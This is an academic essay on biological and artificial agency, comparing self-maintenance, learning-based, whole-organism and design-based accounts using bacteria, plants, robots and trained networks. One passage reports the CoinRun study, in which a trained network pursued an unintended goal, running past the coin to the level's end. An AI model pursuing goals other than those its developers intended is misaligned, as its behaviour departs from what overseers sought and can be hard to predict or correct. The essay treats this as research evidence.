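Critics of the self-maintenance view also doubt that an organism's ability to do different things in different conditions makes it an agent. *E. coli* switches on the genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. This need not be a choice, since a liquid heated from below also switches between patterns of flow. Defenders of the view can reply that the bacterium builds its own switch, including the proteins that detect the two sugars, while the liquid builds nothing.

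DiFrisco and Gawne could accept that answer, since they agree that the parts of a cell work together to maintain it. They criticize writers such as Kauffman, Moreno, Mossio and Jaeger more mildly than the others. They object that these writers define agency by cellular processes that one can explain without mentioning agency, so the word is dispensable. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda requires a scientific notion of agency to have a definite place among causes and to be indispensable to explanations. Self-maintenance plausibly meets the first requirement, and the dispute is about whether it meets the second.

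The biologist Sonia Sultan, one of the main targets of DiFrisco and Gawne's critique, told Quanta Magazine that they misunderstand her view. She regards agency as a physical outcome of natural processes that involves no conscious desire or intention, and thinks researchers can test how widespread it is. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accusing DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He argues that agency is something to explain, not a rival to explanations by mechanism or natural selection. Biologists can describe every molecular step of photosynthesis and still find the word "photosynthesis" useful. Similarly, vision evolved, but explaining it also requires some optics and neuroscience.

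Ball is right that a phenomenon does not disappear when someone finds its mechanism, but his comparison with photosynthesis works only if biologists can tell whether something is an agent, as they can tell whether a leaf is photosynthesising. Bourrat and Barron (2026) suggest a rough first test in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. If a thing could maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment, it is a candidate for having goals. A human gene fails because nothing will copy it unless it sits in the right place in a chromosome. Most organs fail too, since a surgeon would have to reconnect them. A free-living cell passes, as do a hive of bees and some stretches of DNA that carry the instructions for copying themselves around the genome.

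Bourrat and Barron intend the test only for biology, and only to identify candidates. The result depends on what counts as the normal environment, a choice they admit is partly arbitrary. They claim only that things that pass the test have purpose in a weak sense.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, respond to DiFrisco and Gawne with a much more detailed procedure. An investigator first states the behaviour to be explained and the scale, and proposes a boundary for the system. The investigator then identifies the lasting structures that channel faster processes and maps which of them produce or repair which, including everything that comes from outside. The next step is to disturb each structure to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted, and to interrupt it to see whether the system restores or replaces it. Finally, the investigator must repeat the whole analysis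 with other plausible boundaries and timescales.

One of the procedure's several measures is based on the parts that connect what a system senses to what it does, each weighted by its importance. The score is the share of the total weight belonging to parts that the system itself produces or maintains and whose disturbance upsets the connection. *E. coli* makes its own receptors and signalling proteins, so it should score close to 1. A thermostat's strip and contacts are essential to its switching, but it makes neither, so it would score 0.

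To count something as an agent, López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation as well as a high score. The system must contain something that helps to predict its future success, and disturbing this must harm its later behaviour more than an equally damaging disturbance elsewhere would. They do not count synthetic vesicles, tiny chemical compartments that grow and reproduce, as agents, because reproduction does not by itself involve anticipation.

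They list four results that would count against a claim of agency:

- The system only adjusts quantities within a fixed arrangement of sensing and control.
- Disturbing its supposed anticipation has no specific effect on how well it adapts.
- It does not make or maintain the parts that link its sensing to its actions.
- Its apparently new ways of acting fail to keep it viable.

This programme answers the charge that nobody could reject an ascription of agency, although the authors call it preliminary and no laboratory has yet carried it out in full. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the word "agent" is dispensable, since a biologist could run every one of these tests and report the results as facts about repair and prediction without using the word. The investigator must also start by proposing a boundary for the system, whereas Barandiaran and his co-authors wanted the system to define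 its own. Repeating the analysis with other boundaries can show that a result does not depend on one person's choice, but someone still has to decide which boundaries are plausible.

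## The view that agents must learn, represent or respond to reasons

On the self-maintenance view, a bacterium is an agent. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought agency starts only with animals that learn. Like Davidson, he held that agents act for reasons, but he wanted an account of reasons simple enough to fit a rat or a bird. Other philosophers think a creature can act without having reasons, and two of them, Fermín Fulda and Tyler Burge, think even single-celled organisms do.

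### Triggering and structuring causes

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives an everyday example of the problem Dretske wanted to solve. When Ludwig sat down to write his paper, he raised his arm to turn on his computer. There is surely a neurophysiological explanation of why his arm moved, even if nobody can give it yet, and it is hard to see what this leaves for his reasons to explain.

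Dretske's answer is that "why did it move?" can be a question about a triggering cause or a structuring cause. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the difference with a thermostat connected to a garage door. When the day gets warmer, the thermostat's metal strip bends, which closes a circuit and opens the door. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause because it sets off the movement, but it doesn't explain why the strip operates the garage door instead of the air conditioner. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. Whatever gave the bending strip this effect is the structuring cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, uses the example of a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware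 and programming are structuring causes. So even if neuroscience fully explained what triggers a movement, reasons might still explain why the trigger has that effect.

For Dretske, one thing "indicates" another if the two reliably go together. For example, an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate heavy rain that year. A state can indicate many things, but it "represents" one of them, in Dretske's sense, only if its function is to indicate that thing. The strip in an ordinary thermostat represents the temperature because an engineer put it there to indicate the temperature.

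### Machines, plants and animals

In *Machines, Plants and Animals*, Dretske (1999) uses this distinction to say where agency begins. Thermostats, plants and animals all have internal states that indicate something about their surroundings and can change what they do. The three differ in how those states came to have this effect.

An engineer connected the thermostat's temperature sensor to the switch that controls the heating. Dretske's plant example is the scarlet gilia, a wildflower whose blossoms change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season and trigger the change. Natural selection connected this tracking to the colour change by favouring ancestors that changed colour at the right time.

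Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the third case with a bird that pecks at things as it explores and finds that red pellets are good to eat. At first, the visual state that indicates red pellets has no special link to pecking. The rewards create that link, and the bird learns to pick out red pellets. If the same visual state had occurred just as often in front of gravel, pecking would have been rewarded less reliably and the link would probably not have formed. What the state indicates is therefore part of why it now causes pecking.

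Butlin sets out the theory as three conditions for a type of output to be an action:

1. Internal states of some type go together with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in a state of that type.
3. It learns this partly because those states go together with that feature.

A particular peck is an action if the visual state causes it through the link that learning established. Dretske regards the visual state as a simple belief that there are red pellets ahead. He holds that thinking and doing things is not enough to make a creature an agent, because "the thinking must explain the doing". Only the bird has its own reason for what it does, since the engineer's thinking explains the thermostat's behavior and the history of the plant's ancestors explains the scarlet gilia's.

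Dretske needs only the claim that the link would not have formed without the correlation, and this is plausible. One could object that meaning causes nothing, even in the bird, because a series of particular events changed its brain, each with its own physical causes, and a correlation is not a further event that causes anything. But Dretske's claim is weaker and doesn't require the correlation to be such an event.

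It is less clear that the account extends to people. Lockery and Stich use the example of Fred, who walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. He might believe this only because someone has just told him about a beer in the fridge, so no history of rewards has linked that belief to walking. Dretske would have to explain the new belief as a combination of parts that have their own reward histories. Lockery and Stich conclude that his account is a poor model of human thought, but they think it has isolated a kind of representation that is useful in animal psychology. That would be enough for a theory of where agency begins. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, also argues that an animal can have reasons of its own without concepts. She argues that conceptual reasoning carries over to situations far from the thinker's immediate needs, but that a creature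 can act for a reason without being able to reason this way.

### An animal that never learned

Many animals do complicated things they never learned. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske discusses moths that turn away or dive when they hear a bat. A state in the moth's nervous system indicates the bat and causes the dive, but the moth was born with this connection. Dretske thinks natural selection explains why the population consists of moths that dive, but not why any particular moth dives. He therefore denies that the moth dives for a reason of its own.

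Suppose that two birds avoid striped snakes, one from birth and the other since a snake bit it, and that their brains now contain the same connection. Dretske's account surprisingly implies that only the second bird avoids the snakes for a reason. Dennett asked why learning should matter so much, when evolution or design can set up the same relation between surroundings, internal state and behaviour. As Butlin notes, a simple but unsatisfying reply is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents. The reply is unsatisfying because the theory was meant to determine whether they are agents.

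Butlin suggests that Russell and Norvig's idea of autonomy may help, because a system that has learned depends less on the information built into its original form. This is a good reason to care about learning, but this independence comes in degrees. The bitten bird has more of it than the moth, which has very little, and the idea includes no threshold for how much an agent needs.

Requiring agents to have a history of learning also has odd consequences for exact copies. If chance produced an exact copy of an adult human, the copy would walk and talk like anyone else but would have learned nothing. Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent.

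Someone who finds this too strict might drop learning and require only that an agent represent its surroundings. The moth may well do that. But representation might be too common to distinguish agents from other things. Many philosophers deny that reflexes involve representation, because they think a representation must be able to operate apart from the stimulus that normally produces it. Ganson argues in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* that this requirement is mistaken. If he is right, even the narrowing of a pupil in bright light, which nobody considers an action, might involve a representation.

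### A machine that learns

Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks five years earlier. Dretske's claim is also hard to reconcile with how such networks work.

Butlin's example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each training image, the network assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. An algorithm then uses the correct label to adjust the strengths of the network's internal connections, so that the label becomes more likely next time. After enough images, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and it causes that output because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all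 three conditions, yet few people would call it an agent.

The same problem arises with animals. Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's analysis also fits Pavlov's experiments, in which a dog hears a bell before it gets meat and eventually salivates at the bell. The dog's internal indicator of the bell has gained control over its salivation because of what it indicates. By the three conditions, the dog salivates for a reason, but salivating looks more like something that happens in the dog than something it does.

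Butlin would require the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value. This means that the process which shapes the outputs must make use of how they change later inputs, and must serve to improve results over a whole series of exchanges with the environment. AlexNet fails because its answer has no influence on which image comes next. Pavlov's dog seems to fail too, since the meat arrived whether or not it salivated. A rat that learns to press a lever passes, because pressing puts food where the rat can then eat it. (So do programs trained by reinforcement learning.)

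The new condition may exclude more than Butlin wants. He says a program is not an agent if it only learns which of several options brings the most reward, and its choices do not change the situation it faces next. A bird that had learned only to peck at red pellets in front of it would be much like this program, because each peck brings its reward at once. Real birds also learn to fly to places where they can then find food, so they still meet the condition, but the example that introduced the theory is now a doubtful case of agency.

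### Do plants and single cells learn?

Dretske denied that plants are agents because he thought natural selection had fixed their responses. Some researchers now reject this empirical claim. In *Are Plants Cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that plants learn, remember and anticipate, and can literally be called cognitive agents. They are replying to the philosopher Fred Adams, who holds that plants and bacteria respond to the here and now in a hardwired way.

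Not every kind of learning would meet Dretske's conditions. The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves when someone drops it a short distance, but gradually stops if repeated drops do it no harm. The single-celled organism *Stentor* contracts when something touches it, and responds less after many touches. These are cases of habituation, in which a response the organism already had weakens. No internal state gains control over a new kind of output, so the second condition does not seem to be met. *E. coli* is even further from meeting it, because the cell always uses the short-term memory in its methyl tags in the same way.

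Learning by association would be better evidence. In 2016 the biologist Monica Gagliano and her colleagues reported it in pea seedlings. They grew the seedlings in Y-shaped tubes and used the breeze from a fan to signal which arm the light would come from. When the seedlings later received only the breeze, most grew toward the arm where it predicted light. By Dretske's standard, such a seedling would have a reason for growing that way. But Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and reported in 2020 that he found no sign of the effect.

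Lee, in *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*, says that evidence for learning in plants is growing but that their cognitive status is still contested, partly because it is unclear that anything in a plant represents the world in its own right. On Dretske's view, if a plant learned to use an internal state because of what the state indicates, the state would thereby come to represent that thing. So he would have to count peas as agents if the 2016 result held up, but at present he probably doesn't have to.

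### Neither automata nor thinkers

If bacteria do not learn in the relevant way, Dretske must say that they are not agents. Fulda thinks this conclusion comes from a mistaken assumption, which he calls Cartesian, that agency requires cognition. In *Natural Agency* (2017), he argues that this assumption forces us to describe bacteria as either mere automata or full thinkers. Neither description fits, he says, because bacteria adapt to their circumstances too well to be automata but lack the open-ended responsiveness of creatures that think.

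A third possibility weakens the dilemma. As Butlin points out, a heart, unlike a glacier, can do its job well or badly, but it is not an agent. Dretske could similarly say that a bacterium has parts with functions and behaviour that can succeed or fail, but performs no actions. To rule this out, Fulda needs to explain what a bacterium does that a heart doesn't.

He offers one that he calls ecological, in which an agent is a system that responds to affordances. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson and refers to the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a particular creature. *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* (Djedovic, 2020) defines a goal as a state of affairs that the agent attains reliably and in flexible ways, and a repertoire as the range of things the agent could do in a given situation. It defines affordances as what the environment offers the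 agent, given its goals and repertoire. Sugar in the water, for instance, is an opportunity for a cell that can swim to it and digest it, but not for a cell that can do neither. An agent is then a system that favours some parts of its repertoire over others, in response to its affordances and in pursuit of its goals.

None of this requires thought, so bacteria can be simple agents and human beings very sophisticated ones. Djedovic regards cognition as a special kind of agency, in which a system responds to how it takes the world to be, whether or not the world is that way. But *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals that are no use to it, so being fooled can't by itself be a sign of thought.

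### Does a thermostat have a repertoire?

A thermostat has two options, turning the heater on or off. A swimming *E. coli* also has two, running and tumbling, so counting outputs does not distinguish them. We could require that more than one action be possible for the system in exactly the same state and circumstances. But then no deterministic system, whether thermostat or animal, would have a repertoire, and Fulda's account is not supposed to depend on whether animals are deterministic.

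It seems better to understand a repertoire as a set of different means to the same goal. If the heater breaks, the thermostat has no other way to warm the room. An *E. coli* cell that runs out of glucose can swim somewhere else or start making the proteins that digest lactose. Swimming alone would not make the cell much more versatile than the thermostat, but the cell as a whole has several ways to get food. Bennett treated this kind of variety as a reason to ascribe beliefs and desires, but on Fulda's account it can show agency in a system that has neither.

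But this excludes only simple thermostats. Some houses have a heat pump and a backup furnace, with a controller that starts the furnace when the pump cannot keep up. The controller has two means to one goal and chooses between them according to conditions. Fulda could reply that a working furnace is an opportunity for the residents and not for the controller, which gains nothing from a warm room. That may be right, but then the controller fails to count as an agent because the goal isn't its own, and its repertoire is irrelevant.

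### Frankfurt's spider

Fulda and Dretske both start from an idea of what agents need, whereas Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) starts from an example. A spider walks along the ground. Then a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them so that they move in the same pattern. In the first case the spider makes the movements, and in the second they merely happen to it. The same contrast holds between raising your arm and having someone else lift it, but in the spider's case it doesn't depend on having intentions, beliefs or reasons.

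Frankfurt concluded that action is movement under the guidance of the creature itself. The movement need not begin with a mental cause. A driver who is happy with the speed and direction of a car coasting downhill may never touch the controls, but is still guiding the car because he or she is ready to step in if something goes wrong. Guidance by a part of the creature is not enough. When a person's pupils widen in dim light, the movement has a purpose and a mechanism in the body guides it, but the person does not.

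A defender of the standard conception could answer that the spider is active without performing actions. This answer protects the theory but leaves much of what it was meant to explain unexplained, because the difference between doing something and having it happen to one already applies to the spider. Pacherie makes the related point in *Agency* (2026) that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary kinds of agency.

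But the contrast between the two spiders is not enough to identify agents, because it also applies to thermostats. If someone pushes the contacts together, the heater comes on, but we can say that the thermostat did not turn it on. Frankfurt needs the further distinction between guidance by the whole creature and guidance by a mechanism in it. A simple thermostat is arguably just one such mechanism, with no larger whole for the movement to belong to.

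### Burge's primitive agency

Burge develops the idea of the whole creature in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009). He holds that the simplest actions are behaviour we can attribute to a whole organism because the behaviour draws on the coordinated use of the organism's central capacities. A paramecium, a single-celled organism covered in tiny hairs, swims by beating the hairs in a coordinated way. Burge counts this as action, but he does not think it involves perception or any other representation. In his view, perception requires a creature to pick out features of the world as the same under changing conditions, as when we see that a person walking away is not shrinking. A paramecium's sensors just respond to what reaches its surface.

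Burge therefore reverses Dretske's order, holding that organisms acted long before any of them could represent anything, and that perception and reasons came later. *E. coli* also seems to qualify as an agent, since its flagella have to work together for it to swim. Plants are harder to classify. A shoot bends toward light because cells on its shaded side grow longer, which helps the whole plant but may not be something the whole plant does.

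The table compares the four accounts. Where an entry says "probably" or "doubtful", it follows from the author's definition only with some interpretation.

| Case | Davidson | Dretske | Burge | Fulda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bird pecks at pellets it has learned to pick out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A newly hatched spider walks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *E. coli* swims toward food | No | No | Probably | Yes |
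| A scarlet gilia changes colour | No | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| A thermostat turns on the heater | No | No | Not an organism | Doubtful |

Dretske and Davidson disagree about the bird, because Davidson would require it to have language. Dretske and Burge disagree about the spider, but they may be answering different questions. Dretske asks when a creature's own reasons explain what it does, while Burge asks when a movement belongs to the creature. One can consistently say that the young spider acts but has no reason for acting. If agents are simply systems that act, Burge's question is the relevant one, and Dretske has described the first agents to have reasons.

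Burge's account is less helpful for machines because it describes what whole organisms do. Suppose engineers build a six-legged robot that coordinates its own legs and recovers its balance when it stumbles. A boy could tie strings to its legs too, and the robot's walking would differ from the boy's moving its legs in the same way. Anyone who denies that the robot acts would have to explain why it matters that the robot is not an organism.

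## Whether it matters that a system was designed

The most common explanation is that the robot's goals come from its engineers. They wanted a machine that walks, so walking is a derived purpose, one given to a thing by its maker or user. An organism also has intrinsic purposes, which come from its own organisation or needs. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, considers this the most significant difference between organisms and machines. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* concludes about AI that when a machine appears to have agency, the agency is "of external origin" and reflects the people who made it.

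### The argument from derived purpose

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent pursues goals of its own.
2. A designed system has only the goals that its makers or users gave it.
3. If someone else gave a system a goal, the goal is not the system's own.
4. Therefore, a designed system is not an agent.

Most people would grant the first premise in some form. The second is a factual claim, and it may be false of systems that learn. The argument depends most on the third premise, because it is the step from where a goal came from to whose goal it is.

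The third premise is too strong, because it would exclude the sheepdog that gets its goal from a shepherd. One could restrict the premise to systems that had no goals until someone gave them some. But then we need a reason why a system's first goals can't come from someone else when its later goals can.

Nicholson's argument is based on who benefits. The pump in an air conditioner circulates cooling fluid, which helps the machine perform well, and that benefits its owner. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which benefits the elephant, and the chain of benefits ends there. Nicholson concludes that a machine as a whole has a function, whereas an organism as a whole does not, though its parts do.

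Nicholson adds in a footnote that people give organisms an extra function when they domesticate them or modify their genes. A dairy cow has the function of producing milk, but it still heals its wounds and avoids danger for its own sake. So something can have both a derived purpose and an intrinsic one. Nicholson argues that machines have only derived purposes because they do not produce, maintain or repair themselves. But that is a fact about how present machines work, and it would be just as true of the same machines if nobody had designed them.

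### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett (1988) argues in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* that our own purposes are derived too. His paper is mainly about meaning, or what makes an inner state about one thing rather than another, but the reasoning also applies to goals.

Dennett begins with the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector goes into a state he calls Q and accepts the coin. A metal slug of the right size and weight can also put it into state Q, and we call that a mistake. But only the intentions of the detector's designers, owners and users make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and slugs.

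Dennett then imagines the same US-quarter detector installed in Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. In Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the detector has changed. Dennett thinks that how the detector got there determines when its function changes. If a Panamanian drinks company chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it does so correctly from the first coin. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing, and it acquires its new function when someone sees a use for it.

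Dennett's opponents agree about the vending machine but think people are different. To challenge them, he imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for over 400 years, so its owner builds a robot to carry it around. Because the sleeping owner cannot give instructions, the robot must find fuel, anticipate dangers, form alliances with other robots and make its own plans. Some of these plans may go against the owner's interests, for example if another robot talks it into a different mission.

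If nothing designed can have purposes of its own, this robot has none. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes, and we are related to our genes much as the robot is to the sleeper. We exist only because our bodies and brains helped genes persist, though we can now ignore that goal and adopt others. Dennett concludes that our purposes derive from natural selection, a process that has no foresight and represents nothing.

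Anyone who accepts this must either deny that people are agents or give up the third premise, and the second is much easier. Even Dretske, an opponent of Dennett's who tied reasons to learning, conceded part of the point about the robot. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire meanings of its own, though it could not have them when it was first made. In principle, then, the robot is no worse off than an animal that has not yet learned anything.

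### Does natural selection design anything?

One answer to Dennett is that natural selection cannot give organisms purposes because it has none. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that Darwin's comparison of natural selection with animal breeding is misleading. Breeders have minds, so there is a fact about which traits they are breeding for, and we can ask them. We cannot ask natural selection whether it favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. Fodor makes the same point in *Against Darwinism* about a mechanism for catching flies. If all the flies in a place are "ambient black nuisances", and nothing else is, then selecting creatures that catch flies also selects creatures that catch ambient black nuisances.

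The examples do not rule out a fact of the matter. If the Arctic had been brown, white fur would have made bears easier to see, so whiteness helped them only because it matched the snow. This is true whether or not anyone has ever considered it. Dennett similarly says that hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because of the rhythm of their beat. Some cases may remain undecided even after we consider what would have happened in other surroundings. Dennett accepts this and thinks the meaning of some human thoughts is undecided in the same way.

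But Fodor's contrast between breeders and natural selection weakens the comparison with the robot. As Dennett admits, the robot serves a person who wants to wake up in 2401, whereas genes want nothing. A defender of the third premise can therefore say that nobody *gave* organisms their goals, and that only a maker with a mind can deprive a system of goals of its own. This would save the premise, but it is hard to see why the maker would need a mind. If an engineer designed one robot and blind trial and error produced another exactly like it, it would be strange if only the second had goals of its own.

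The better answer to Dennett is that organisms get their purposes from what they need now, not from their history. Nicholson holds that a heart has its function because of what it now contributes to the organism. On this account, the coin detector moved to Panama differs from a bacterium. Its new owner can make accepting a US quarter a mistake by deciding to use the detector differently. Moving *E. coli* to another country and deciding to use it differently would not make consuming sugar a mistake, because whether sugar is good for the cell depends on the cell's metabolism.

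This answer also avoids the problem of exact copies, which Dretske's account shares with other accounts that depend on history. According to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, some philosophers hold that a state can have content only if a process such as natural selection gave the underlying structures their function. If purpose depends on present need instead, a chance copy of *E. coli* has purposes as soon as it exists.

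A related dispute about which things have interests raises the opposite difficulty, that history may give purposes to too many things. The philosopher John Basl considers an account in which selection gives organisms without feelings a welfare. According to the review of *The Death of the Ethic of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Basl argues that anyone who gives such organisms moral status on this basis must also give it to many things that nobody wants to include. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, objects to relying on selection and examines an account based on organisation instead. Having interests is not the same as being an agent, but both disputes depend on whether history can give a thing purposes of its own.

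If present need is what matters, the argument from derived purpose no longer works in its original form. A revised version would exclude existing machines because they lack the right kind of needs, and it would be irrelevant that people designed them.

### A heart has a function but does not act

A purpose that comes from an organism's needs does not by itself make something an agent, as the example of the heart showed. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, suggest that agency belongs to the whole organism, while functions belong to its traits. They count a system as an agent if its purpose is to reach some state, it responds to changes around it in the way that best achieves that state, and it is itself a cause of the result. The last condition is meant to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

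On this proposal, functional behaviour is what a part does and agential behaviour is what the whole organism does, which is close to Frankfurt's view. The distinction is hard to apply to processes inside organisms. The heart speeds up when its owner is frightened, so a process can depend on the rest of the body and still be functional. Running away is agential, even though a mechanism in some part of the body helps explain it.

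Desmond and Huneman discuss a bacterium swimming toward sugar, an example of chemotaxis, which we can apparently explain without mentioning agency. A mechanism connects the sugar to the swimming, and natural selection explains why the cells have this mechanism, because cells with it reproduced more and crowded out the others. They think this kind of explanation may be adequate for chemotaxis, but they doubt it works for all behaviour, especially when organisms cope with conditions their ancestors never met.

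*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* turns this doubt into a theory. It argues that if natural selection has shaped a goal-directed behaviour, the organism causes that behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower causes its own. To make the point precise, it writes

B = *f*(Γ)

where Γ stands for everything the organism senses, B for what it does, and *f* for the rule that connects them. The organism carries out the rule, but natural selection explains why it has this rule and not another. Being directed at a goal is therefore not enough for agency.

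This theory requires the organism to settle something that selection left open. For example, when a lion approaches a grazing gazelle, the gazelle's inherited mechanisms for feeding and escaping briefly conflict. If selection has not also supplied a rule for resolving this particular conflict, the gazelle resolves it, and whatever it does next is its own doing. On this theory, the gazelle is like a judge who weighs the details of a case rather than one who reads the sentence off a table that somebody else drew up.

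This explains why a heart is not an agent, since it doesn't decide between feeding and fleeing. But it is unclear how much natural selection leaves an organism to decide. The theory assumes that the more strongly activated mechanism wins, and selection may have strongly influenced how strongly a lion activates each one. Machines can face similar conflicts, as when a robot lawnmower has a low battery and half a lawn left to mow. If its programmer made it return to the charger whenever the battery falls to 20 per cent, the programmer has decided what it does, but the programmer has decided much less if the robot learned from experience when to go back.

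Under the theory, natural selection can produce the capacity to deliberate, as long as it does not also determine the results. An engineer could presumably do the same. On this account too, a designed system can be an agent, depending on how much its designers decided in advance.

### Cases that are partly designed and partly natural

Some systems are hard to classify as either organisms or machines. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Michael Levin complains that people who sharply separate the two often don't specify which machines they mean. He thinks this sharp separation also creates unsolvable pseudo-problems about cyborgs and other partly engineered beings. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, finds such cases useful because things that are both artefacts and organisms force us to clarify how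 the two are supposed to differ.

They also help distinguish two criteria that usually give the same result. The origin-based criterion is that a system acts only if its goal did not come from a maker or user. The present-organisation criterion is that a system acts only if it now maintains itself and what it does helps it to do so, whatever its history.

**Engineered bacteria.** In 2010 Justin Gallivan's laboratory reported that it had modified *E. coli* to seek out and break down the weedkiller atrazine. The researchers used a strain without CheZ, a protein that removes phosphate from CheY. Such cells tumble constantly and hardly get anywhere. The researchers added a gene for CheZ that worked only in the presence of atrazine, so that atrazine made the cells swim. They also added a gene that let the cells break atrazine down. The cells gain no obvious benefit from seeking out atrazine or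 breaking it down.

A bacterium announced in 2016 is more thoroughly artificial. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesised a genome with only 473 genes and put it into a cell of another species, and the resulting cells grew and divided. The researchers did not know what 149 of the genes did, but kept them because the cells needed them to survive or to grow at a reasonable rate. Much of even this bacterium's design therefore came from natural selection.

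**Constructs made from frog cells.** In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Levin and two colleagues built the first "xenobots". A computer program tested many arrangements of simulated skin and heart muscle cells and kept those that moved best. The team then built some of these designs by hand from frog embryo cells. The constructs, each less than a millimetre wide, crept along the bottom of a dish as the heart cells contracted, and they closed up again after being cut. They lived for days on the yolk in their cells. Later versions made of skin cells swam by beating tiny hairs and pushed loose cells into piles, some of which became new swimmers. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, Bongard and Levin (2021) argue that biology's machine metaphors should be updated to reflect what modern machines do.

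In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues grew human and mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses encoded the position of the ball, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. After a hit the neurons received predictable pulses, and after a miss they received random ones. Within about five minutes the rallies became longer, which did not happen in cultures that received no feedback. The researchers suggested that neurons tend to change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable. If so, the experimenters used a tendency the neurons already had. But the culture's survival does not depend on how well it plays, because technicians keep it warm and fed regardless.

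In 1996 Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada reported an experiment with a small wheeled robot whose simulated battery lasted about 20 seconds. They scored its controllers for moving fast and staying away from walls, and bred new controllers from the best ones. Entering a charging area refilled the battery, but the scoring gave no reward for going there. After 240 generations, the robot explored the arena and returned to the charger just before its battery ran out, a behavior the researchers had not programmed.

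*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) mentions another case, in which artificial agents evolved to forage in competition with others. The agents kept making choices suited to competition when researchers tested them without competitors. Their behaviour reflected the conditions in which they had evolved rather than the task they now faced.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a game in which a character earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network usually ran past it to the right-hand end. They had wanted the network to get the coin, but we can predict its behaviour better by supposing that it wants to reach the right-hand end. So if the network has any goals at all, the second premise is false of it.

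The table gives the verdict of each criterion on these behaviours:

| Behaviour | Origin-based criterion | Present-organisation criterion |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* seeks atrazine | Not an action: researchers supplied the goal | Not an action: it doesn't help the cell, which still acts in other ways |
| A cell with 473 genes takes in food | Unclear: researchers chose the genes, but evolution had produced them | Probably an action |
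| A frog-cell construct creeps along a dish | Not an action: a program chose the shape for its movement | Doubtful: it heals, but moving does not help it to survive |
| Neurons return the ball | Unclear: researchers set up the game but may not have supplied the tendency | Not an action: the culture's survival doesn't depend on the game |
| An evolved robot returns to its charger | Possibly an action: nobody specified this goal | Not an action: it keeps the robot running, but the robot cannot make or repair its parts |
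| A trained program runs past the coin | Possibly an action: its makers wanted something else | Not an action: the program does not maintain itself |

The origin-based criterion was supposed to exclude machines, but it excludes those that do what their makers intended and may admit those that do something else. A program would then become an agent because of a flaw in its training. A defender could reply that the makers are the source of everything the training produced, including the goals they didn't intend. But by the same reasoning, parents would be the source of every goal their children acquire.

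Horibe and Suzuki give a more careful argument for excluding trained networks. They grant that these networks meet two of their requirements for an agent, since the networks compress their input and use the result to control what they do next. But people specify the objective that shapes a network's organisation, most obviously when they train a language model on human ratings of its answers. A bacterium's organisation instead comes from its own activity in keeping its metabolism going. Horibe and Suzuki therefore class the bacterium as a minimal agent and the network as a system with an imposed design.

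CoinRun casts doubt on the inference from an imposed objective to an imposed goal, because the objective shaped the program without determining what it would pursue. Horibe and Suzuki propose detecting agency in a bacterium by changing its environment and seeing whether it reorganises itself to preserve its metabolism. This tests what the bacterium can do now, so one could apply the same test to a cell made in a laboratory.

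### What would settle the question

Some parts of the disagreement depend on evidence. Experiments like the one with CoinRun can show whether a system pursues only what its makers intended. Biologists can also test whether a system lasts as long when they prevent a behaviour, which would help with the frog-cell constructs. Researchers can put a system into conflicts unlike anything in its history to find out how much a designer or natural selection decided in advance.

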